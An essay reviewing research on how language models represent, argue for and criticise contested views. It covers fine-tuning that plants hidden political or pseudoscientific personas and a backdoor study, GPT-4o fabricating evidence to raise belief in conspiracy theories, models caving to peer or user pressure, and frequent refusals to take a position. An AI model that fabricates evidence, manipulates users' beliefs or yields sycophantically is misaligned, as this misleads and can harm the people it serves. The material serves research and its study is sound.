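Suppose people hold four views about spelling: keep it, reform it completely, fix only the worst words, or let usage decide. A model that lists all four, plus four that nobody holds, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5, and its readers couldn't tell the real views from the invented ones. A model that lists only "keep it" has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, and its readers might not realise that anyone disagrees.

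Directly asking for several views helps. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, scored small models on how well their answers matched a list of reference perspectives. An explicit request raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.6 to 27.2, and that of a Llama model of the same size from 17.4 to 21.2. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score to 46.7 without an explicit request. The training rewarded matching the references, avoiding repetition and keeping to a format. It didn't penalize answers for including perspectives that weren't on the list, so it did little to discourage the model from inventing some.

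Models can under-represent minority views even when the prompt contains them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise opinions that 3,000 people had written on ten public questions, and found that the summaries gave minority positions too little weight. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the opinions were in the prompt. A model trained on human ratings scored the summaries. Its scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.48, though general-purpose chatbots did worse as judges.

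Users can also narrow an answer by stating their own opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A user who wants the full range of opinion on spelling reform will probably do better not to begin by saying they support it.

High coverage would still reveal little about discredited views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The view that the Earth is flat meets neither criterion, so a model could score a perfect 1 without being able to argue for it.

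### What developers tell their models to do

Whether a model will argue for a view also depends on its developer's rules. In February 2025, OpenAI revised its published rules, called the Model Spec, and said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, although models still had to withhold things like detailed instructions for building a bomb.

The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the spec's rules and their levels of authority. By default, models should take an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, but users can change both of these user-level rules. So a model should give a balanced answer to a plain question about spelling, but argue the reformers' case when a user asks for it. Users cannot change the rules against hateful content and promoting violent extremism, and models refuse some requests because of them.

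OpenAI has since cited the rule about the opinion spectrum when discussing how the document leaves room for interpretation. In a 2026 explanation of its approach, it said it did not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

The philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of *Claude's constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's rules for Claude. In it, she and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Where the evidence is clear, as with the roundness of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly. The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or a role-play the user has set up does not count as lying. Claude can therefore write a speech on request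 arguing that the Earth is flat, while denying that it is flat when someone sincerely asks.

Published tests of even-handedness mostly concern politics. In November 2025, Anthropic released one that compares a model's responses to paired requests from opposing political sides. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted competing views to receive equal depth and engagement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models now have successors.

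Claude models graded those responses, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Such a response is a serious failure for a user who asks for the argument for a minority view and gets a polite summary of both sides.

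According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI's October 2025 political tests check whether ChatGPT expresses personal opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from one side. The tests mainly measure default behaviour, so a model could pass all of them and still write a weak case for a minority view such as phonetic spelling.

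## How training on one subject shifts opinions on others

Prompting a model to argue for phonetic spelling affects only one conversation. A publisher who wants a chatbot that always supports spelling reform might instead fine-tune a model on a few hundred answers in favour of it. This could also change what the chatbot says about the metric system, which the publisher probably would not expect. The model may treat the training answers as evidence about who is speaking, and answer other questions as that person would.

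### Opinions that come in bundles

If someone wants lower taxes on capital, we can guess something about their views on prison sentences, although neither opinion implies the other. Such opinions form a bundle, meaning that people who hold one tend to hold the rest. A model trained on people's writing learns these bundles because they help it predict what an author will write next.

Suppose a model represents two types of author, conservative and progressive, as equally common. On any tax question, 80% of the conservatives and 20% of the progressives favour the lower tax. On prison sentences, 70% of the conservatives and 30% of the progressives favour longer ones. With no information about an author, the model's best estimate of the chance that they want longer sentences is 50%. One answer in favour of a lower tax raises this to 62%, and three such answers raise it to 69%. Further answers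 on tax can't raise it above 70%, the share of conservatives who want longer sentences.

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models make use of the bundles of opinions that real people hold. The data came from 564 Americans who had rated 64 statements from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true). An earlier statistical analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups that people tended to accept or reject together, including one about ghosts and the supernatural and one about partisan disputes such as gun control. The researchers described a respondent to a model, gave it that person's rating of one statement, and asked it to predict the person's other ratings.

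With the description alone, GPT-3.5's predictions were off by 1.70 points on average. Adding a rating from the same group reduced the error to 1.34, while a rating from a different group reduced it only to 1.67. The improvement was greatest for supernatural beliefs, where the error fell from 2.58 to 1.26. On partisan topics, none of the four models tested improved by more than 0.13, probably because the description already included the person's political leaning.

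Models' opinions on different issues are also more closely linked than people's. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are loosely connected. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models answer US surveys as people with given demographic details and party loyalties. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the comparison. However, it answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

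### A century inferred from bird names

Fine-tuning can provide the same kind of evidence as a prompt, but it stores the result in the model's weights. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated bird names, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Most people who used those names lived in that period, so each example makes a 19th-century author more likely. A model that adopted all the period's beliefs might also say that light travels through the aether, even though the fine-tuning covered only bird names.

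Such effects are hard to foresee. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for ordinary-looking training data that causes unexpected behaviour. A 19th-century persona was one of the search's eight targets. Machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and picked a behaviour that each would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. Some of the effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again, so chance also plays a part.

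### From economics to crime

The bird names and most of Ye and colleagues' targets have nothing to do with politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether training a model on measured, defensible answers about one subject could shift its politics on others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about economics, music, food safety, workplace policy and similar subjects.

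The economics set had 200 questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. One question was about what governments should tax. The right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital and profits harm efficiency the most, and the left-leaning answer was that capital income goes mostly to the rich and can be taxed effectively. The researchers checked that the answers were only about economics.

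They call the effect ideological generalisation: a model infers an ideological identity from narrow training data and applies it to subjects that the data never covered. To measure it, they had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing) and calculated:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Breadth is the range of subjects on which this shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt containing a few examples:

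amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

The few-shot prompt gave the original model five question-and-answer pairs from the training set and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. Graham and colleagues averaged the results over five random draws of examples. Negative numbers in this table are shifts to the right:

| Subject | Right-leaning fine-tuning | Right-leaning prompt | Left-leaning fine-tuning | Left-leaning prompt |
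|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Average of ten subjects outside economics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Fine-tuning on economics shifted the model's answers on all ten other subjects in the direction of the training data. On the environment, for example, fine-tuning moved the model 0.24 further right than the prompt did (an amplification of −0.32 − (−0.08) = −0.24).

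Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting shows the direction of the shift and fine-tuning enlarges it. Their results support this for left-leaning economics. The right-leaning prompt, however, hardly moved the model outside economics, and on criminal justice it moved it slightly left. GPT-4.1 already leans left, and five examples may not be enough to overcome that on other subjects. The comparison is also uneven, because fine-tuning used 200 examples, four times each. But five examples produced most of the shift on economics itself, so the difference in the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

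### How well the controls hold up

Training on the balanced economics answers also moved the model slightly right on all ten subjects, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. The balanced answers may instead have pulled a left-leaning model to the centre, since its score on new economics questions went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint. As a negative control, the researchers asked about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the political scores of those answers barely changed.

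A GPT-4.1 judge might share the biases of the model it judges, so the researchers also ran a test without a judge. The models had to choose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option on 159 questions. They chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time after right-leaning economics training, 60% after balanced training and 84% after left-leaning training.

The effect was weaker on Google's Gemma 3 12B, where training on right-leaning economics moved the average score by −0.04 and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09. The balanced data moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data, so the judge's scores alone are poor evidence of a right-wing shift in Gemma. The forced choices are better evidence, since Gemma picked the left-leaning option 38.6% of the time originally, 32.1% after balanced training and 20.7% after right-leaning training.

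One result doesn't fit the idea that the models infer a person from their training text. Graham and colleagues asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose right over left 44.5% of the time. This rose to 49% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 36.1% after left-leaning training. Choices between east and west didn't change. Conservatives presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so some of the shift seems to come from associations between words.

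### Which person the model becomes

Training data that wasn't about politics also shifted GPT-4.1's political opinions. Answers expressing a taste for country music moved it right on most of the same subjects as the economics sets, and answers expressing a taste for pop, indie and hip-hop moved it left. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written like a human resources consultant's advice with an emphasis on diversity, produced a shift about 90% as large as left-leaning economics did. Practical business and finance questions produced a shift about three quarters as large as the academic versions did. Rewriting the economics and music answers in a chatbot's usual tone weakened the effect.

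In a third kind of music data, the answers defended classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor. The model trained on them moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, which showed that the inferred person doesn't have to belong to a party. In a presentation of the work, Graham and colleagues say that the models seem to adopt specific personas rather than becoming purely right-wing, and that they don't yet know the mechanism.

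Some of the personas were extreme. Models trained on right-leaning economics sometimes endorsed genetic explanations of racial differences in intelligence, and a model trained on left-leaning economics defended political violence. The second example is weaker evidence of an extreme persona, because the prompt asked for the strongest case for violent revolution, and a steerable model should make that case when asked.

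A fairer test used eight questions that only asked for the model's opinion of a group or topic, such as immigrants or gay marriage. The original model gave no extreme answers in 20 attempts at each question. After training on right-leaning economics, 28% of the answers were extreme, and after training on country-music tastes, 51% were. Training on left-leaning economics produced 1% extreme answers, and training on balanced economics produced none.

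The simple calculation with two types of author can't produce this result unless extreme views are common among the authors who fit the training data. The model may have inferred a caricature of a right-wing economist, which would fit Bang and colleagues' finding that models link opinions too closely. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have weakened the earlier training that suppresses such answers. Some evidence supports this explanation too. On 85 questions designed to probe for far-right views, many of them leading, balanced economics training raised the average extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28, as much as right-leaning training did. In a rerun with more samples, the right-leaning data had the larger effect, so both explanations may be partly correct.

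### Food safety and pseudoscience

Graham and colleagues also tested a set of related beliefs that evidence can confirm or refute. They wrote three answers to each of 100 questions about food safety. The first was accurate and technical. The second was meant to keep the accurate content but was written in the style of a wellness magazine, with references to purity and contamination. The third was false, with advice such as trusting one's senses over a thermometer.

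The judge scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0, for rigorously scientific, to 1, for credulous or typical of wellness culture:

| Subject | Original score | Change after accurate answers | Change after wellness tone | Change after false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science in general | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
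| History | 0.11 | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.86 |
| Hobbies (negative control) | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The control fails here because even answers about hobbies changed a great deal. A likely reason is that the scale counts a wellness style as well as false beliefs, so a model that has only picked up the tone scores higher on any subject. Scores on Tam's partisan direction can also reflect style as well as claims.

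A second test, which depends less on tone, used 40 messages in which users described dangerous delusions or harmful plans, such as stopping insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes. The judge scored the replies from 0 (fully endorsing the delusion) to 1 (fully pushing back). The original model scored 0.74, and training on accurate, technical answers raised the score to 0.82. Training on accurate content in a wellness tone lowered it to 0.58, because the model often sympathised with users when it should have corrected them. Training on false content lowered it to 0.10.

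Training on the false answers also damaged the model's general ability. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, so poorer reasoning may explain some of its credulity. The wellness-tone model scored 94.5%, so poorer reasoning can't explain its weaker pushback. This makes it the more worrying case for a developer, who could check every fact in the training data, find nothing wrong, and still get a model that corrects dangerous beliefs less often.

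After training on false food advice, the model tended to accept claims framed as challenges to the mainstream, whether they came from the left or the right. Distrust of experts seems to connect these beliefs. The effect resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one subject also affects a model's answers on others, but the false beliefs here share a recognisable outlook.

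### When the expected split doesn't appear

A model may not follow an association that seems obvious to a researcher. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal US states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

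Both fine-tuned models changed, but in much the same way. Terry asked them nine questions about politics, with answers from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability of each number. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The original put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely, and sometimes gave gay marriage a 1 where the original had almost always given it a 9.

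When Terry asked the models to explain their most unusual answers, they sometimes defended the answers, but they also contradicted themselves, said they had meant another number or wrote nonsense. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or that it made them less coherent and their answers noisier. The data may also not have described a plausible person, since nobody has 99 favourite teams. Nine questions and one training run for each region are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but the study shows that a change in a model's opinions need not mean it has adopted a coherent new outlook.

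### Moving one opinion without the others

When a model has learned that certain opinions go together, a historian can ask it for the opinions of a Victorian physicist without listing them all, because the model can infer most of them from the period. The same associations make it hard for a developer to change one opinion without changing others.

A few-shot prompt is a quick way to check for side effects before training, but it would not have revealed that training on right-leaning economics affects views about crime. Testing the fine-tuned model as well, on subjects far from the training data, is safer. Such tests can still reveal only the shifts that researchers think to check for, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge about their own hand-picked subjects.

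Diluting the training data reduces these shifts somewhat. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary questions on topics such as programming, the average shift from training on left-leaning economics fell by half but remained significant on all ten subjects. The shift from training on right-leaning economics nearly disappeared and was significant on only two subjects.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried to stop this spread by freezing some of a model's neurons during training. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on one political topic at a time and looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics (general neurons), and fewer than 1% differed only on particular topics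 (topic-specific neurons). Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic. Freezing the general neurons reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20% on average.

The usual training settings may not offer a better solution. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. Across five models, the two rates approximately followed a line:

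z(rate on another subject) = a + b × z(rate on the trained subject)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so when these changes made the behaviour spread less, it was mostly because the model had learned it less well.

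Training only certain layers changed the slope. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose a model starts out giving unsafe advice 50% of the time on both subjects, and training raises the rate for medicine to 84%. The rate for home repairs would then rise to about 74% with the steeper slope and 64% with the shallower one. But the choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy, and the researchers didn't test political opinions.

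A prompt avoids much of this problem when a user needs a view only some of the time. The right-leaning examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1's answers on economics almost as far as fine-tuning did. They left its average position on other subjects nearly unchanged, even though the model was told to apply the same values everywhere. The left-leaning examples did shift its answers on other subjects, but a prompt's effect ends with the conversation.

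## Whether voicing discredited views and criticising accepted ones are one ability

A model can be able to speak for rejected views without being good at finding fault with accepted ones, even though arguing for a flat Earth requires saying something against a round one. The model that Graham and colleagues trained on false food advice accepted fringe claims more readily than before and corrected dangerous delusions less often. A scientist who wants a tough reader for a new paper therefore can't assume that a model able to voice rejected views will be one.

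### The argument from voicing to criticising

The case for treating them as one ability runs as follows:

1. To voice a rejected view well, a model must state its supporters' objections to the accepted view.
2. Those objections are criticisms of the accepted view.
3. So a model that can voice the rejected view well can criticise the accepted one.

Whether a model has to criticise the accepted view when it voices a discredited one depends on what the user asks for. A model can write a horoscope in an astrologer's voice without criticising astronomy. But a speech meant to convince people who think the Earth is round that it is flat has to give them some reason to doubt their view, so persuasive writing does require criticism.

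If a criticism is any reason offered against a view, good or bad, then the objections are criticisms and the conclusion follows. But the conclusion is weaker than it seems. Someone who asks a model to criticise an accepted theory usually wants sound objections, preferably ones that experts haven't already answered, and the premises don't guarantee either.

### A bad critic and a better one

In 1838 the English writer Samuel Rowbotham watched a boat move away along a straight canal and reported that he could still see it six miles off, when the Earth's curve should have hidden it. His objection has the form of a good scientific one, because he tested a prediction of the accepted view and reported an observation that contradicted it. It fails because air close to the water can bend light around the curve. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace repeated the test in 1870 with markers well above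 the water and found the curvature. A model playing a flat-Earther can repeat Rowbotham's objection fluently whether or not it accounts for refraction.

Wegener's objections in 1920 varied in quality. Many geologists thought the same fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic because land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Wegener made the good objection that continental rock is lighter than the rock under the oceans, so a land bridge could not sink into it. But he also relied on old longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by metres a year, and those measurements were wrong.

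A model that spoke faithfully for Wegener in 1920 would have made both points with the same confidence. It would have been no more skilled at voicing him than at voicing Rowbotham. The criticism would have been better because it used Wegener's reasons, which were better than Rowbotham's.

### Three grades of criticism

Criticisms also differ in how much the critic has to add to what others have written. The sunken land bridges provide an example of each grade:

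| Grade | What the critic does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | States an objection that someone has already published | Gives Wegener's point about light continental rock |
| Applying | Uses a known kind of objection against a new claim | Makes the same point when a geologist proposes a new land bridge |
| Finding | Identifies an error that nobody has published | Notices the conflict with rock densities before anyone else does |

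A model can write a persuasive speech for a rejected view by repeating existing arguments. If it has to defend a view such as flat Earth in a debate, its opponent may raise a point that no flat-Earther has written about, and the model must then also apply those arguments to a new case. Neither task requires it to find new errors in the accepted view, because an advocate can be convincing with old material. The ability to voice discredited views is therefore evidence that a model can repeat objections to accepted ones, and perhaps apply them, but not that it can find new errors.

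Judging whether an objection succeeds is a further ability. A critic who finds a real error must have judged it to be one, but a critic who repeats an objection need not have judged anything. Bayes' rule shows what a judge has to estimate:

odds that the view is wrong, given the objection = odds beforehand × P(objection this convincing | view wrong) / P(objection this convincing | view right)

As a model gets better at voicing every view, a reader can learn less from how convincing it sounds. Suppose 5 in 100 accepted claims in some field are wrong, and a convincing objection is ten times as likely to turn up against a wrong claim as against a right one. Finding such an objection raises the odds that the claim is wrong from 5:95 to 50:95, so the chance that it is wrong rises from 5% to about 34%. If the objection comes from a model that can argue equally well against anything, it is just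 as likely to turn up against a right claim as a wrong one, and the chance stays at 5%.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Experiments show how well a language model can persuade people without sound objections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The analysis included only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75. A separate fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

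These are the average changes in belief in those studies:

| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was not told to be accurate, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. In the first study, people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). But refutation moved more people by at least 40 points (16%, compared with 7% for promotion).

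The participants chose the theories and replied to the model, so it had to fit familiar kinds of argument to a particular person's doubts, which is at least close to applying them. But an automated fact-check rated 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims as false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

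Corrections worked well, at least immediately. After the first study, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and had a model rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant worried about chemtrails ended at 10%. However, the model in the second conversation was instructed to rebut the claims, so its success is no more evidence of judgment than the original persuasion was.

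The effect of telling GPT-4o to be accurate is better evidence. The instruction cut the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, although nobody told the model which claims were false, so it could evidently tell many of them from true ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Costello and colleagues describe conversations in which the model began by arguing for a theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts.

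The model still raised belief by 4.6 points while saying mostly true things. It could stress suggestive facts and leave out their context, so checking each statement would not have exposed what was wrong with the argument.

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models from different developers. They found no consistent advantage for the truth across the models, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. They also asked people to write a social media post. Models that argued against a theory made the posts considerably more accurate, while models that argued for one had little effect on the posts' accuracy.

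### Doubt without an argument

A user's doubt alone gives a model no reason to change its answer about a scientific finding. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether such doubt still leads three small open models into false balance, where they treat settled science as one opinion among several. The test covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, with users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

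None of the three models shifted to false balance in reply to a single message. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often with a strong sceptic as with a neutral user. Qwen2.5 7B asserted the consensus somewhat more with the sceptic, but in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

Cheon concludes that Mistral seems robust only because it largely fails to detect the scepticism in messages. A simple classifier reading the internal activity of Llama or Qwen perfectly separated neutral from strongly sceptical messages, but it scored only 72% on Mistral. Mistral did become more assertive over five turns of growing pressure, though, so it must detect some of the scepticism.

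Firmness in one subject also didn't carry over to others. When a sceptical user repeated a climate myth, Llama corrected it in more assertive language, but it used less assertive language for vaccine myths. In the five-turn climate conversations, it corrected myths more firmly but stated plain facts less firmly.

Most of these measurements count phrases, so they can't show whether a model's reply addressed the sceptic's objections. A model can defend the consensus by repeating it more forcefully, without judging any objection to it.

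### When someone supplies an argument

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested what happens when the prompt does contain arguments. They took 107 disputed issues from a Britannica website, along with human-written arguments for each side, and asked nine models neutrally worded questions about them. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. They call a model open-minded on an issue if different sets of arguments lead it to different positions.

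All nine models changed position on many issues, and Grok 3 did so most. When shown no arguments, a model took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. A few arguments had the opposite of their intended effect. After being shown only the case against banning TikTok, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a ban.

Arguments in the prompt also affected whether a model answered at all. Claude Opus 4 refused to give a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but far less often when it contained any, even balanced ones.

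A smaller experiment gave similar results. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) presented four models with 62 political statements and scored their agreement from −2 to 2. Mistral's average score was −0.28 without an argument in the prompt, 0.79 with an argument in favour and −0.58 with one against. The models' scores hardly changed on some statements, including one about the superiority of "our race".

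Kaur takes the shifts as a sign of sycophancy. That is plausible, but a careful person who heard only one side might also move toward it. Kaur also found that the strength of an argument affected how often models moved toward it, which suggests some sensitivity to quality. Triedman and Shmatikov chose questions without an objectively correct answer, so their test can't distinguish good judgment from being easily persuaded.

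These results are evidence against the idea that models can only defend their default views. They also suggest that a user who wants a model to examine an accepted position can put the best published objections in the prompt, though the model may then give them too much weight.

### Resisting bad pressure and accepting good corrections

Questions with known answers make it possible to separate judgment from mere willingness to move. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer questions alone, then told each one that several other models all disagreed with it. They measured two rates:

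resistance = correct answers kept / correct answers that wrong peers challenged

receptivity = wrong answers corrected / wrong answers that right peers challenged

A model that never changes its position has a resistance of 1 and a receptivity of 0, while one that always gives in has the reverse. A good judge would score high on both measures.

When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They abandoned 54.8% on GPQA, which has harder science questions, and 71% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts. The peers swayed the models slightly more when they gave a one-line reason and less when they claimed to be certain. Because these reasons supported wrong answers, the models were responding to the presence of a reason without reliably judging whether it was good.

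When one peer gave the correct answer and the rest were wrong, models abandoned 15.3% of their MMLU answers, down from 22.8%. This modestly supports having some model voice a minority view, provided that the view is right.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried five ways of prompting a model to resist pressure when it answered immediately. All five fell near one line, with receptivity dropping as resistance rose. The strongest published method raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. An instruction can make a model stick to its answers more, but it also makes the model reject more good corrections.

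Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised both resistance (by 7.2 points) and receptivity (by 9.6) on MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it involved the same trade-off as the other methods. Reasoning provides independent evidence about who is right only if the model can derive the answer, which it can't do for a forgotten date.

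### Two refutations in mathematics

The clearest counterexamples to the view that models can only defend a consensus come from mathematics. One concerns two problems that computer scientists have studied for decades. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n². In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take time proportional to n³.

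Researchers had found only slight improvements, none of which lowered the exponents 2 and 3, and many came to assume that nothing could. In *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu listed the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses among the three main ones in fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast algorithms can be. Researchers relied on these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

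Both hypotheses are false. They ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The gain is tiny in practice. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, ignoring constant factors.

An Anthropic model found the central algorithm after an employee set it to investigate open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed an algorithm that solved the problem faster than the constructions assumed was possible, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It wrote 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and a model verified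 the main theorems in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer.

Much of the material had already been published. The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Researchers had also proved that a fast method for finding certain triangles in networks would give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Once the model found a fast method for a suitable version of the problem, the same proofs showed that the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were false.

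This was an example of "finding", the highest of the three grades, and it involved no voicing, because nobody asked the model to speak for people who doubted the hypotheses. So a model can show that an accepted view is wrong without playing a dissenter.

A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture a few months earlier. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near each point. The mathematician Terence Tao states the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new: if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

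The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026). In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had used Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Gao gives counterexamples in every dimension above two.

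Tao pointed out that a short calculation confirms the counterexample but that brute force was very unlikely to find it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that a general map of the same degree has 360 adjustable quantities, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once.

However, people could have found the counterexample without AI. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, later described a route that uses only very elementary mathematics (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). People also helped to choose the problem. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

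A model's default answer can lag well behind what models can find. A day or two after the counterexample was announced, Cook (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and the problem was still open, which was presumably correct when its training data ended.

The result was very different when a model was told that the old view had failed. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes telling ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the disproof and asking whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might therefore exist. The model constructed a four-variable counterexample without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one with three variables. Nobody reports giving the same task without the news, so we can't say how much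 the news contributed.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

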